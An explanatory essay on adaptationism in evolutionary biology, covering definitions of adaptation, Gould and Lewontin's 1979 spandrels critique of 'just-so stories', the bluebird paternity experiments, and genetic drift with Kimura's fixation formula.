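# Just-so stories and the critique of adaptationism in evolutionary biology

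## What is an adaptation, and when is its explanation called a just-so story?

Adaptationism is a family of views that give natural selection first place in evolution, in explanations of evolution, or in research on it. Critics hold that biologists too readily assume a trait exists because it is useful, and settle too quickly on the first plausible account of its use. An account accepted in this way is popularly called a "just-so story". Gould and Lewontin (1979), a palaeontologist and a geneticist at Harvard, gave the criticism its best-known form. Following the dispute requires a few terms from evolutionary biology, especially "adaptation", which biologists use in several senses.

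### Selection, fitness, drift and descent

A trait is any describable feature of an organism, such as the length of a giraffe's neck. Natural selection acts on a trait when individuals differ in it, offspring tend to inherit their parents' version, and the difference affects how many offspring an individual leaves. Suppose a few animals in a herd of the giraffe's short-necked ancestors had slightly longer necks, reached leaves the others could not, and raised more calves as a result. If the calves inherited the longer necks, the herd's average neck length would increase over the generations.

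Fitness measures that reproductive success. *Evaluating the Adaptive Fitness of Circadian Clocks and their Evolution* defines the fitness of a genotype (the genes an individual carries) as the average lifetime contribution that its carriers make to the population after one or more generations. Strength and long life increase fitness only if they increase that contribution. The biologist Michael Menaker taught this with a fable about two lions. The mighty lion rules his pride into old age but is sterile, so his fitness is zero, while the feeble lion mates in secret and passes on his genes even if he dies young.

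Traits can also become common by luck. If a flood drowns a quarter of a small herd, including most of the long-necked animals, the next generation will have shorter necks even though neck length did not affect which animals drowned. Biologists call such chance changes in gene frequencies genetic drift. It is strongest in small populations, because in large ones the accidents tend to cancel out.

A phylogeny is the tree of descent that connects a set of species. The giraffe's closest living relative, the okapi, has a much shorter neck, which suggests that the neck lengthened on the giraffe's own branch. Comparing a species with its relatives can also change which trait needs explaining. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, an introduction to the philosophy of biology, imagine a bird that flies south for the winter. If all the bird's closest relatives live in the south all year,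 then the new behaviour is the flight north, to the brief abundance of the northern summer. The return journey may be only a side effect of that flight rather than, as one might guess, an adaptation for avoiding the cold.

### Three senses of one word

"Adaptation" can mean a process, the product of that process, or simply current usefulness. Lewens (2008), in *Adaptation*, compares the first two senses to those of "marriage", which can mean the act of getting married or the resulting union. Adaptation can likewise mean the process by which giraffes came to suit their surroundings, or the neck that the process produced.

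The process sense is ambiguous, since an individual can adapt within its lifetime without any evolution. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Adaptation*, the report of a February 2025 workshop, Edelaar, Dingemanse and colleagues distinguish four ways in which organisms come to match their environment. If pale animals live on pale sand, for example, predators may have eaten the dark ones, which is natural selection. The animals may instead have changed colour as they grew, moved to sand that matched them, or altered the ground they live on. All four routes lead to the same match, so an observer who sees only the match cannot tell which of them produced it. The participants concluded that the field may not need a single set of terms and advised authors to explain what they mean by theirs.

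Confusing an adaptation, the product of selection, with a trait that is useful now causes more trouble in the dispute over adaptationism. Lewens points out that a screwdriver is good at levering the lids off paint tins, but that is not what it is for. Many biologists therefore separate adaptive traits, which raise fitness now, from adaptations, which also need the right kind of history. Sterelny and Griffiths give the example of reading, which is plainly useful in most modern societies. It has spread in a few thousand years without genes for reading, and it probably rests on older, more general mental capacities. On their account, reading is adaptive but not an adaptation.

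### Definition by history and definition by present fitness

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober put the historical requirement into a formal definition. As Lewens reports it, a trait is an adaptation for a task in a population if and only if it became common there through selection for it, and was advantageous because it helped perform that task. So even if giraffes use their long necks to feed on high leaves, the neck is an adaptation for doing so only if necks lengthened because longer ones helped giraffes feed there.

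Sober's definition does not require selection to have shaped the trait gradually. Lewens imagines a fox born with a complete pair of working wings, which catches more chickens than its rivals and leaves winged descendants until the whole population has wings. The case is absurd, but the wings would count as adaptations for flying. A more serious objection is that the definition makes it trivially true that selection explains adaptation, so Darwin seems not to have discovered this. Lewens answers that Darwin's claims about particular traits, such as eyes and wings, are still real discoveries because each could have been false.

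The biologists Hudson Reeve and Paul Sherman proposed the main alternative in 1993. They defined an adaptation as the variant of a trait that gives the highest fitness among a specified set of variants in a given environment. In *Adaptations*, Reeve and Sherman (2001) restated the definition in terms of reproductive success. To apply it to the giraffe, a biologist would list the neck lengths that might plausibly arise and ask which would result in the most descendants in the giraffe's present surroundings, regardless of the neck's history.

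Reeve and Sherman left history out of their definition of adaptation because they wanted to know why some traits prevail over conceivable alternatives. They also doubted, as Sterelny and Griffiths explain, that biologists can reconstruct evolutionary histories accurately. If the definition includes a claim about the past, every use of the word "adaptation" is subject to that uncertainty. On their approach, finding that a trait outperforms its likely competitors is evidence that selection favoured it, and the claim about its history is a separate inference.

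Specifying the set of variants matters because the question "what would we be like without eyes?" has too many answers. We might have evolved some other sense organ and done just as well, or we might die of infected eye sockets, in which case eyes would seem to be adaptations for keeping infection out. Comparing real eyes with slightly different eyes avoids this problem. Lewens sees less reason to require that an adaptation be the fittest variant in the set, since a trait can contribute a great deal to fitness even if some plausible alternative would have been better.

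The two definitions conflict in the case of a bacterium that Sterelny and Griffiths describe. It takes up a piece of DNA from another bacterium and, for the first time in the history of life, makes a protein that protects it against a certain antibiotic. Where the antibiotic is present, it does better than its neighbours, so its resistance is immediately an adaptation by Reeve and Sherman's definition. By Sober's it is not one yet, because selection has had no time to spread it. A zoo polar bear's white coat is an adaptation by Sober's definition, because it has a history of selection for camouflage in snow, but it may not be one by Reeve and Sherman's, because white need not be the fittest colour available against grey concrete.

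Some traits are a problem for the historical definition as Sober first stated it. For example, a trait may spread through a population by drift and then stay common because individuals without it do worse. Selection explains why the trait is still there, but the trait fails the definition because selection did not make it prevalent. To fix this, Lewens counts recent selection, including selection that only maintains a trait. An adaptation is then a trait that natural selection built or maintained because of one of the trait's effects. A trait's current utility is what it does for its bearer now, whatever it first evolved for.

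Other historical definitions are narrower. In 1982, Gould and the palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba proposed reserving "adaptation" for traits that selection built for their current function, and calling a trait that has since taken on a new function an exaptation. According to Sterelny and Griffiths, feathers first helped to regulate body heat and only later served in flight. Sterelny and Griffiths see little use in the distinction, because the later use in flight also explains why there are so many feathers. Lauder (1993) describes a stricter procedure that depends on phylogeny. Researchers measure how well the ancestral and newer forms of a trait perform, and call the newer one an adaptation only if it performs better and arose after the conditions of selection changed.

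If adaptations include traits that selection only maintains, then, as Lewens concedes, few inherited traits will be useful now without counting as adaptations, since selection begins to act on a trait as soon as it has a use. The distinction between current usefulness and adaptation still matters when weighing evidence. Showing that a long neck helps a giraffe feed today leaves open whether the neck lengthened for that reason, and critics usually use the phrase "just-so story" for explanations that skip this question.

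### How Kipling's title became an accusation

Rudyard Kipling published his *Just So Stories* for children in 1902. They began as bedtime tales for his daughter Josephine, who insisted on hearing them "just so", without a word changed. Each explains how something came to be, often an animal's most striking feature. In one, elephants have trunks because a crocodile once seized a young elephant by its short nose and pulled.

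Writers on evolution soon began using the title as an insult, though not at first against natural selection. Glenn Branch traces this history in *Just-So Stories*, an article for the US National Center for Science Education (NCSE). In 1918 Lancelot Hogben compared Kipling's elephant to the theory of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that offspring inherit changes their parents acquire during life. The comparison fits because all later elephants in the story inherit the stretched nose. In 1935 the anthropologist Earnest Hooton used the phrase against colleagues who had given the tarsier, a small primate, a central role in human ancestry. Gould used it in a 1977 magazine essay. Anthony Gottlieb's *New Yorker* article, reposted by ProSocial World (2012), suggests that Gould may have been the first to use it pejoratively, in 1978, but Branch's examples rule that out. Many authors also credit the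 phrase to the 1979 paper, but Olson and Arroyo-Santos (2015) point out in *How to Study Adaptation (and Why to Do It That Way)* that neither the phrase nor Kipling's name appears there.

In biology, calling an adaptive explanation a just-so story now means that it is fanciful, that nothing could refute it, and that people accept it because it sounds plausible. Gould called the giraffe's neck the "canonical" case. In the familiar account, giraffes have long necks because selection favoured ancestors that could reach high leaves, and we know it did because giraffes have long necks and eat high leaves. No one observed the ancestral herd, the variation in it or the advantage of longer necks. Olson and Arroyo-Santos call this reasoning circular, since the trait is the only evidence for the selection that is supposed to explain it.

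The same lack of evidence leaves room for rival explanations. Male giraffes fight with their necks, so perhaps longer-necked males won more mates, and females have long necks only because both sexes develop in much the same way. The existence of the long neck fits this account as well as the first. Olson and Arroyo-Santos give other examples. Flowers that smell of rotting flesh may attract flies where bees are scarce, or may drive plant-eating animals away. For the armour plates of sticklebacks, a group of small fish, one review listed six adaptive explanations that the available data could not distinguish between.

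Any account of how a trait evolved has to describe a sequence of past events, and a new hypothesis normally begins with a fact that its author already knew, so neither feature makes an explanation a just-so story. An explanation becomes one when people accept it although no result would have counted against it. The two accounts of the giraffe's neck can avoid this charge if their defenders commit to predictions that could fail. If competition for high leaves lengthened the neck, reaching them should help giraffes most when food is scarce. If fighting lengthened it, longer-necked males should win more contests and father more calves. Either account is a just-so story if its defenders would keep it even if its predictions failed.

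Olson and Arroyo-Santos draw the line somewhat differently, by the amount of direct evidence. Quantity alone is not enough, because even many observations lend little support to an explanation that would have fitted the opposite observations equally well. But they rightly warn that testing has limits. Even the best-supported explanations rest on assumptions about variation, heredity and fitness in ancestors that nobody can examine, and biologists accept those assumptions because they would account for the data if true. A test therefore has to rely on consequences of the past that are still visible today. Branch suggests more simply that when a hypothesis lacks evidence, critics could say so without implying that its author writes fiction.

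### The quarrel before 1979

Biologists had argued since the nineteenth century about how much natural selection explains. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at the idea independently, disagreed about this. Darwin thought selection was the main but not the only means of change. He also allowed for the inherited effects of use and disuse, and for parts that change only because their growth is tied to that of other parts. Wallace came to believe that nearly every feature distinguishing one species from another is useful or once was, but he exempted the human mind, which he thought selection could not have produced. Novick recalls in *One Kind of Adaptationism* that even Darwin ranked the fit of organisms to their conditions as the "higher law", above the body plans they share, because he thought shared plans were themselves inherited from former adaptations.

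The dispute took mathematical form around 1930. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* calls Ronald Fisher's book *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* the central text of adaptationism. Its main idea is that selection is the only important influence on how traits evolve. Sewall Wright, in a 1931 paper and later work, argued that chance could also help a species adapt. He pictured a species divided into small, partly isolated groups. Drift may carry one group through a series of less fit forms that selection alone would have weeded out, and selection can then take that group to a better form than its neighbours have reached. Migrants spread the improvement to the other groups. Field biologists debated the same issue, and Arthur Cain and Philip Sheppard in 1954 and Maxime Lamotte in 1959 published competing explanations of the visible differences among land snails.

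In 1968, Motoo Kimura extended the debate over the role of selection to molecules. His neutral theory holds that selection plays little or no part in determining the variation in DNA and protein sequences within natural populations. The theory caused immediate and lasting controversy, though many biologists who think selection dominates the evolution of limbs or behaviour now accept much of what it says about molecules.

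Ecologists were moving in the other direction in the same years. William Hamilton's 1967 work on how parents divide their resources between sons and daughters became a model for "strategic" explanations, which show that an observed trait is the best available in its circumstances and treat selection as the only important cause. These models met little resistance at first, but sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of evolution, met a great deal once it was applied to humans. The ant specialist E. O. Wilson made the field famous with a book mostly about other animals, but The New York Review of Books observed that his public reputation came from extending the book's ideas to human nature and institutions. According to Gottlieb, Gould had no objection to the work on bees, wasps and ants, and mainly criticised the claims about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia nevertheless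 rejects the view that the 1979 paper was little more than an attack on sociobiology, and treats it as one important event in a much older debate.

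## What did Gould and Lewontin charge?

The 1979 paper began as a talk at a 1978 symposium on adaptation held by the Royal Society of London. The society invited Lewontin, who had publicly doubted the adaptive claims of sociobiology, to put the contrary view. Gould recalls in *The Pattern of Life's History* that Lewontin was busy and disliked flying, so Gould wrote almost all of the text and delivered it in London. Arthur Cain, one of the zoologists who had argued over land snails in the 1950s, summed up the meeting. By Gould's account, Cain spent the whole summary attacking the paper and said that Gould and Lewontin knew adaptation to be true but disliked the politics of sociobiology.

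The published version, *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), contains no new data. Gould and Lewontin attacked a faith in natural selection "as an optimizing agent", which they believed had dominated evolutionary thought in England and the United States for forty years. They complained that biologists confused what a trait does now with why it arose, would not consider alternatives to adaptive explanations, and accepted speculation because it was plausible.

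### A dome in Venice and a shortage of meat

The argument starts in St Mark's Basilica in Venice, where a round dome rests on four rounded arches set in a square. Where two arches meet at a corner, a tapering triangular area remains between their curves and the rim of the dome. Mosaics cover these areas, which Gould and Lewontin called spandrels. In each spandrel under the central dome, an evangelist sits at the top, and below him a man representing one of the biblical rivers pours water into the narrowing space at the bottom.

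The builders wanted a dome on four arches, and the triangles came with that decision. The mosaicists then used them so well that a visitor might think the builders made the triangles to hold the pictures. Gould and Lewontin thought this view reversed the order of events. The triangles also influenced the decoration above. A round dome has no structural need for quarters, yet the artists divided the ornament of every dome but one into four to match the corners below. Gould later stressed this detail against biologists who regarded by-products as mere nooks and crannies, to show that a side effect can shape much of what comes after it.

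Anyone who claimed that the triangles exist to hold the evangelists would be reasoning like Dr Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide*, who believes we have noses in order to wear spectacles. The "Panglossian paradigm" in the paper's title refers to him.

The next example, from anthropology, is Michael Harner's 1977 proposal that the Aztecs practised human sacrifice because they were chronically short of meat. E. O. Wilson used the idea a year later to illustrate an inherited human disposition to eat meat. Gould and Lewontin preferred the view of another anthropologist, Marshall Sahlins, who saw the sacrifices as one part of a religious and political order that also upheld social ranks and the payment of tribute. In his view, that order supplied the bodies, and people then made use of some of them. Gould and Lewontin also reported that many experts doubted the shortage, since other protein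 was available and only people of high rank, who already had enough to eat, received the flesh. These doubts weaken Harner's proposal more than the comparison with the mosaics does, because they are evidence against his premise. The comparison only offers another possible order of events, which Gould and Lewontin presented as a strong suspicion.

Gould and Lewontin chose these examples deliberately. Gould explained that nobody resisted the point about the dome because it threatened no one's views, whereas opening with a biological example would have put strict Darwinians on their guard.

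### Two steps and four habits of argument

Gould and Lewontin describe the "adaptationist programme" as a routine with two steps. In the first, the biologist divides the organism into traits and explains each as the best design for some function. They object that organisms do not come already divided, and their favourite example is the human chin. The chin may be a by-product of how the jaw grows, even though no other primate has one and, according to Nautilus, neither did Neanderthals or Denisovans. The lower jaw grows in two regions, one that holds the teeth and one that forms the bone beneath, and a chin could appear when the upper region shrinks more than the lower. Selection could then have acted on the teeth or the jaw without favouring a chin.

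Whether a trait counts as an adaptation depends a good deal on how one describes it, as *Adaptationism and trait individuation* argues with the same example. If the trait is the protruding region of bone, it may be a by-product of other changes in the skull and jaw. If it is the shape of the chin, sexual selection has probably acted on it to some extent, which would make it an adaptation under some definitions.

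The other step is to explain an imperfect trait by supposing that improving it would have made something else in the organism worse, and that the whole animal is the best available compromise. An even longer neck might help a giraffe feed, for instance, but overtax its heart. Such trade-offs are often real, and biologists can measure them, but Gould and Lewontin object to assuming them. If only trade-offs can keep a trait from being perfect, then selection explains badly made traits as well as well-made ones. Pangloss argues this way when he calls his own syphilis indispensable because the voyage that brought the disease to Europe also brought chocolate.

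Gould and Lewontin expected biologists to object that everyone accepts drift and other causes besides selection. They replied that biologists accept these causes in principle but rarely use them when studying an actual organism. They illustrated this with four habits of argument.

One habit Gould and Lewontin criticize is replacing a failed adaptive explanation with another. Biologists once thought that the zigzag shell edges of some clams and brachiopods (sea animals that resemble clams) made the shell stronger, and later that they worked as sieves to keep out large particles. They explained horns, antlers and tusks first as weapons against predators, then as symbols in the rivalry between males. They explained the facial build of the Inuit first as an adaptation to cold, then as one for powerful chewing. Gould and Lewontin allow that the newer explanations may all be right. They only question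 whether the failure of one adaptive explanation should always lead to a search for another.

A weaker version of the same habit is to assume that some purpose exists without naming it. In 1978 Costa and Bisol looked for a link between the genetic variety of deep-sea animals and the stability of their environment. They found none and suggested that different groups of animals must have different adaptive strategies.

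A biologist who has no good explanation for a trait can blame our ignorance of how the organism lives. Wallace did so in 1899, when he insisted that every detail of colour and form in land snails must be useful, even in snails that seemed to share the same surroundings. He argued that differences in plants, insects, sunshine or wind too slight for us to notice might matter greatly to a snail. He may have been right about some snails, but no observation could have disproved his claim.

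The remaining habit is to consider only a trait's present use. Gould and Lewontin found an example at Boston's Museum of Science. On a sign beside a fibreglass *Tyrannosaurus*, the museum called the animal's tiny front legs a puzzle, since they could not even reach the mouth, and suggested that they might have helped the animal rise from lying down. Gould and Lewontin did not doubt that the legs had some use. But earlier relatives had longer forelimbs, so biologists need to explain why the limbs shrank. In the abstract they joke that males may have used their little arms to titillate females, but that this would not explain how the arms became so small.

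Gould and Lewontin thought it more likely that the forelimbs shrank as a side effect of changes in growth that enlarged the head and hind legs. They did not test this, so in 1979 their explanation had little more evidence than the museum's. But they did say what evidence would be relevant, namely measurements of how the sizes of different body parts change together.

### Why a failed explanation never counts

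Gould and Lewontin say they would object less if biologists could reject an adaptive explanation after it failed a definite test, since biologists would then consider other kinds of explanation. They give two reasons why this seldom happens. First, when one adaptive story fails, biologists replace it with another, and they can always invent more. Second, biologists accept many stories merely because they are consistent with natural selection, even though it is always possible to come up with a plausible story.

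The two faults make each other worse. If biologists tested every story severely, a large supply of stories would do little harm, because most of the false ones would fail. But when the standard is low, someone who keeps trying will eventually find a story that passes.

The paper's one detailed case is an experiment that David Barash published in 1976 on mountain bluebirds, North American songbirds that raise their young in pairs. Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near each of two nests while the resident male was away looking for food. When the resident male returned, Barash counted his aggressive approaches to the model and to his mate. He did this three times at each nest, at ten-day intervals, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards. In the first trial, both males were very aggressive to the model and less so, though still substantially, to their mates. In the later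 trials, aggression to the model declined steadily, and aggression to the females fell almost to zero.

Barash interpreted this as a defence against raising another male's young. Before the female lays, a strange male at the nest might father her eggs, so her mate gains by driving him off. If other females are available, he may also gain by driving her off, since she has perhaps already mated with the stranger. Once she has laid, he has no more reason to attack. Barash concluded that his results were consistent with evolutionary theory.

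Gould and Lewontin agreed that the results were consistent with Barash's explanation, but pointed out that a male that had already tested the stuffed bird might recognise it and leave both it and his mate alone. Barash could not tell these explanations apart, because every male that saw the stuffed bird after laying had also seen it earlier. A simple test would be to show it for the first time to males whose mates have already laid. These males should show little aggression if males guard their paternity, but should be as aggressive as Barash's were at first if his had merely learned that the stuffed bird was harmless.

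The learning explanation accounts for the decline, but not for the males' aggression towards their mates on the first occasion, which is the stranger part of the result. It also doesn't exclude selection, since the ability to recognise a harmless dummy may itself be an adaptation. Gould and Lewontin found that Barash's very small experiment lacked a control, and they were right that he needed it before drawing his conclusion.

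Eugene Morton and colleagues repeated the work in 1978 on a close relative, the eastern bluebird, and added a stuffed female. They hoped to confirm Barash's result but could not. No male turned on his mate after inspecting the model, at any stage of nesting. Females attacked the female model more than males attacked the male one, and one female flew off with the model's head.

Morton's group then proposed an adaptive explanation for both results. They suggested that replacement females might be plentiful among Barash's mountain bluebirds and scarce among their own eastern bluebirds. A male mountain bluebird who drove off a mate that might have strayed could then find another, but a male eastern bluebird would do better to keep his mate. They wrote that both studies gave results consistent with evolutionary theory, "as we presume any careful study would". Gould and Lewontin asked what good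 a theory is if no careful study could count against it.

That is a fair reply to the remark but less fair to the explanation, because two species may differ in this way. Researchers could check by counting the unpaired females in each population, or by removing a female and seeing how soon her mate finds another.

Later DNA tests have shown that the danger Barash had in mind is real, at least in eastern bluebirds. UGA Research Magazine describes a study in which 19 per cent of chicks were not the offspring of the male paired with their mother. Even so, the males that Morton's group watched did not attack their mates. One could argue that so much infidelity should favour jealous males, or that it is to be expected where males are tolerant, and the figure is compatible with both arguments.

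### How much a plausible story is worth

The 1979 argument was "purely qualitative", as *Splendor and misery of adaptation* puts it. The simple calculation below makes the complaint more exact, using numbers invented for illustration.

Suppose a biologist thinks a trait is equally likely to be an adaptation or a by-product, and then finds a plausible adaptive story for it. How much this should change her mind depends on how likely she was to find one even if the trait were a by-product. Suppose she is inventive enough to find a story for 95% of adaptations and 90% of by-products. Given 100 of each, she would find stories for 185 traits, 95 of them adaptations. Finding a story therefore raises the probability that the trait is an adaptation from 50% to 95/185, or about 51%.

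Now suppose she derives a prediction that holds for 80% of adaptations but only 10% of by-products. Of the same 200 traits, 90 pass this test and 80 of those are adaptations, so a success raises the probability that a trait is an adaptation to 89%. A failure lowers it to 20/110, or 18%.

| What the biologist finds | How often, if the trait is an adaptation | How often, if it is a by-product | Probability of adaptation afterwards |
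|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible story fits | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| No plausible story fits | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| The prediction holds | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| The prediction fails | 20% | 90% | 18% |

The story actually fits adaptations more often than the prediction does. It is worth less as evidence because it fits by-products almost as often.

The calculation also shows that a fitting story is weaker evidence when biologists keep trying new stories until one fits. Suppose that any single story, chosen in advance, would fit 60% of adaptations and 45% of by-products. If it fits, the probability of adaptation rises to 57%. A biologist who may try up to five stories, each with the same independent chance of fitting, will find at least one that fits for 99% of adaptations and 95% of by-products. If she reports only that she found one, the probability is back to about 51%. She can avoid this by also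 counting the stories that failed.

Barash's result was weak evidence for his explanation because the rival explanation also predicted a decline in aggression.

In real cases the percentages are unknown, and some adaptive explanations fit far less easily than others. An eye has a lens, a light-sensitive surface and muscles, arranged so that together they form an image. Few by-products would have parts arranged like this, so the fit is strong evidence by itself. The charge is stronger against explanations of simple traits, such as a small limb or a patch of colour, because people can think of many uses for them.

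### What Gould and Lewontin did not claim

Gould and Lewontin, like Darwin, considered natural selection the most important mechanism of evolution but not the only one. Gould later added that he knew of no way other than natural selection to build well-adapted structures, and that no serious biologist disputes how well the hand and the foot work. He and Lewontin asked biologists to also seriously consider other causes, such as chance and the linked growth of different parts.

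How much Gould and Lewontin wanted to conclude from this is less clear. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell pointed out in 1992 that one can read their paper in three ways: as a demand that biologists test adaptive hypotheses before accepting them, as a call to accept several kinds of explanation, or as a claim that non-adaptive explanations are better. The bluebird case supports the demand for tests, but it doesn't show that non-adaptive explanations are better, because nobody established what caused the males' behaviour.

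Parts of the paper go well beyond a demand for tests. In the abstract, Gould and Lewontin argue that ancestry, development and the general architecture of the body constrain organisms very tightly, and that these constraints matter more than selection in determining which paths evolution can take. Selection could still be the most important mechanism if constraints determine which paths are open and selection causes most of the change along them. But the claim about constraints is a claim about how organisms evolve, so examples of poor reasoning by biologists cannot show that it is true.

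### Are the spandrels really spandrels?

Critics also disputed the architecture. Steadman explains in *The spandrels of San Marco (or rather, the pendentives)* that a spandrel, in the strict sense, is the roughly triangular area left on either side of an arch in a rectangular frame, and that it has no important structural purpose. The curved triangles that connect a dome to the supports below it are pendentives.

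The choice of word matters because pendentives, unlike spandrels, may not be leftover spaces. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that they are not, because the builders of St Mark's could have used brackets, or squinches, which are small arches built across the corners of the square. In his view, the builders chose pendentives largely for their appearance, as suitable surfaces for Christian images.

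Robert Mark, a historian of structural engineering, replied in 1996 that Dennett's alternatives would have worked only for much smaller domes. But Mark did not agree with Gould and Lewontin either, because pendentives are essential parts of the building. They carry the dome's weight to the columns, and heavy masonry behind each of them keeps the dome from pushing the columns outwards.

Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, answered that he and Lewontin had meant the number and shape of the triangles. A dome on four arches leaves four tapering areas, whatever function the masonry in them serves. This defence is reasonable for the number and shape, but it does not extend to the pendentives themselves, which Olson (2019) calls "perfect examples of adaptation". As with the chin, whether there is an adaptation depends on which feature one treats as the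 trait.

The correction complicates the paper's complaint about replacing one purpose with another. Someone who learned that the triangles were not built to display the evangelists and then, out of habit, looked for another purpose would correctly conclude that they hold up the dome.

Steadman considers the whole dispute tangential to the biology, and the distinction between present use and origin still holds despite it. Mark reached his conclusion by working out how the dome's weight travels and what other supports could have carried it, and he could not have reached it from how well the mosaics fit.

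The example gives less support to the idea that organisms are full of spandrels. Olson credits the paper with encouraging biologists to study the limits that development places on variation, which he considers a major improvement in method. Selection needs variation, so a trait that could not have been otherwise cannot be an adaptation. But he finds almost no examples of spandrels in the next forty years of research literature. Gould had offered several candidates in 1997, including the masculinised genitals of female hyenas and the cavity in which some snails brood their young.

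## What besides selection can produce a trait that looks designed?

Gould and Lewontin listed five alternatives to the view that selection built a trait for its present use. Selection is involved in most of them, but it may, for example, have acted on a different part of the body or only after the trait existed.

### Chance

Genetic drift can eliminate a useful version of a gene and spread a useless one until every member of the population carries only that version, at which point biologists call it fixed. A new mutation begins as a single copy in one individual, so even a helpful one may vanish because its carrier drowns or happens not to pass it on.

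Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, calculated how often a new mutation escapes such accidents. Let N be the number of breeding individuals, each with two copies of the gene, and let s be the advantage that each copy of the new version gives its carrier. In each generation, selection changes the new version's frequency, x, by sx(1 − x) on average, and chance adds a variance of x(1 − x)/(2N).

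Now let u(p) be the probability that a version at frequency p eventually becomes fixed. It must equal the average of the probabilities from all the frequencies that the version might have one generation later. This condition leads to a differential equation in which x(1 − x) cancels, leaving u″ = −4Ns u′. A lost version has no chance of fixation and a fixed one is already there, so u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. The solution is

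u(p) = (1 − e^(−4Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

A new mutation is one copy among 2N, so p = 1/2N and

u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

Suppose the mutation raises fitness by 1%, so s = 0.01. In a large population the denominator is almost exactly 1, so u is 1 − e^(−0.02), or about 2%. Roughly 98 of every 100 such beneficial mutations disappear.

A harmful mutation can also become fixed. If s = −0.0001 and N = 1,000, its probability of fixation, u, is about 0.00041. That is about 81% of the probability for a neutral mutation, which is 1/(2N), or 0.0005. If N = 100,000, u falls to less than one in a billion billion.

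| Effect of each copy on fitness | Chance of fixation, N = 1,000 | Chance of fixation, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.01% better | 0.061% | 0.020% |
| None | 0.050% | 0.0005% |
| 0.01% worse | 0.041% | practically zero |

Whether selection or drift determines a mutation's fate depends mainly on the population size (N) multiplied by the mutation's selective advantage or disadvantage (s). Gould and Lewontin point out that when many genes influence a trait, selection on each may be so weak that drift fixes inferior versions of many of them. They also cite the low odds that a new mutation will become fixed, to challenge biologists who assume that the right mutation will eventually appear and spread. That argument concerns how long adaptation takes more than what selection can achieve. A mutation with a 1% advantage has an even chance of becoming fixed at least once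 if it occurs 35 times, and it occurs more often in large populations because they have more gene copies that can mutate.

Koonin (2016), in *Splendor and misery of adaptation, or the importance of neutral null*, applies this reasoning to introns, stretches of a gene that the cell has to cut out of the gene's working copy before making a protein. Some introns contain useful genes, but most contain no detectable ones, and their sequences differ even between close relatives. Each intron is slightly harmful, because mutations at about 25 positions can spoil the cutting. Bacteria have effective populations (the N that matters for drift) of around a billion, so selection can remove even slightly harmful DNA. Animals have effective populations nearer 10,000 to 100,000, and Koonin concludes that they keep most of their introns because selection is too weak to remove them.

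Drift can produce what looks like a planned division of labour. Suppose an accident duplicates a gene that does two jobs. One copy may then lose the first job and the other copy the second, and neither loss is harmful at the time. Afterwards the organism needs both genes, and a biologist might think that selection had favoured two specialists. Koonin suspects that such losses explain much of the complexity of our cells' molecular machines, several of which have different parts where simpler ancestors had identical ones.

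He therefore wants biologists to assume neutral evolution until they find evidence of selection. That is a sensible starting point for introns, because each one does very little harm and the populations are small, but less so for an eye, because drift would have to fix a long series of changes that all happened to improve the image.

### Parts that grow together

Selection on one part of the body often changes others, because the same genes and hormones affect several parts. Gould and Lewontin's main example is brain size. Among adults of one warm-blooded species, brain size tends to increase with body size raised to a power between 0.2 and 0.4, so an animal twice as heavy as another has a brain about 15% to 32% larger. Many biologists, including Gould in 1974, had looked for an advantage in this relationship. But Russell Lande had calculated from breeding experiments on mice that selection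 for body size alone gives a power of 0.35, so the usual relationship needs no adaptive explanation of its own.

Across the major groups of vertebrates, brain size increases as roughly the 0.66 power of body weight, so an animal twice as heavy as another has a brain about 58% larger. Gould and Lewontin accept that selection probably produced this relationship, because it recurs in so many kinds of animals.

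They also describe mites, flies and beetles that breed while still larvae. The young develop inside their mother, eat her from within, and are eaten by their own young a few days later. These animals feed on fungi that are plentiful but soon gone, so selection favors fast breeding. The larval body comes with breeding early, so it would be a mistake to look for the advantages of having that body as an adult.

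*Why did the human brain size evolve?* presents a more ambitious by-product explanation. In its model, selection acts directly on the number of mature follicles in the ovaries, and the large human brain and long childhood evolve as by-products. The growing brain is useful at first and slightly harmful towards the end. The model is weaker evidence than the mouse results because the experimenters knew what they were selecting for, whereas nobody observed selection on our ancestors.

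### Selection without a better fit, and a better fit without selection

As another alternative, Gould and Lewontin separate selection from "adaptation", which here means a good match between organisms and their surroundings. They use an imaginary case of Lewontin's in which a mutation doubles the number of eggs a female lays. Suppose each female normally lays 100 eggs and there is food for only two of the young. A mutant that lays 200 eggs has twice as many young competing for the food, so the mutation spreads until every female has it. Two young per female still survive, but now 198 die instead of 98. If a predator then learns to hunt the more plentiful young, the population may shrink, even though selection still favours the more fertile females.

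The larger clutch is still an adaptation by Sober's definition, because it spread by giving its bearers more surviving young than their neighbours had. But the population is no larger than before, and its members are no better suited to where they live.

A trait can also fit its environment without selection having produced the fit. Many sponges and corals have shapes that suit the currents around them, and the current itself may produce much of this fit by influencing how they grow. Genetically identical members of a single colony can take different shapes in different spots, so genetic differences cannot explain this variation. Many water insects grow into smaller adults when the temperature is above or below their optimum. A biologist who finds that body size varies with climate might wrongly conclude that each population has adapted genetically to its own conditions.

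Edelaar and colleagues explain that natural selection is only one of four processes that match organisms to their environment. Each process can do this within a single generation, so the speed of a change does not necessarily show which process caused it. The processes can also interfere with one another. For example, an animal that can change colour has less reason to look for sand that matches it.

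To find out why animals on pale sand are pale, a biologist could mark individuals and see whether the dark ones die, turn pale or leave. If they turn pale, each animal's colour would depend on where it grew up, but selection may still have produced the ability to change colour.

### Several equally good solutions

Selection can favour a result without determining how a population reaches it. West Indian land snails of the genus *Cerion* almost always have white, thick, squat shells on windy, rocky coasts, and Gould and Lewontin accept the usual adaptive explanations. But the snails have at least two ways of developing a white shell, two of thickening it and three of making it squat. All 12 combinations occur in the Bahamas. Gould and Lewontin doubt that it is worth asking why one combination is better for the snails of eastern Long Island and another for those of Acklins Island. The two populations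 may have started in different directions.

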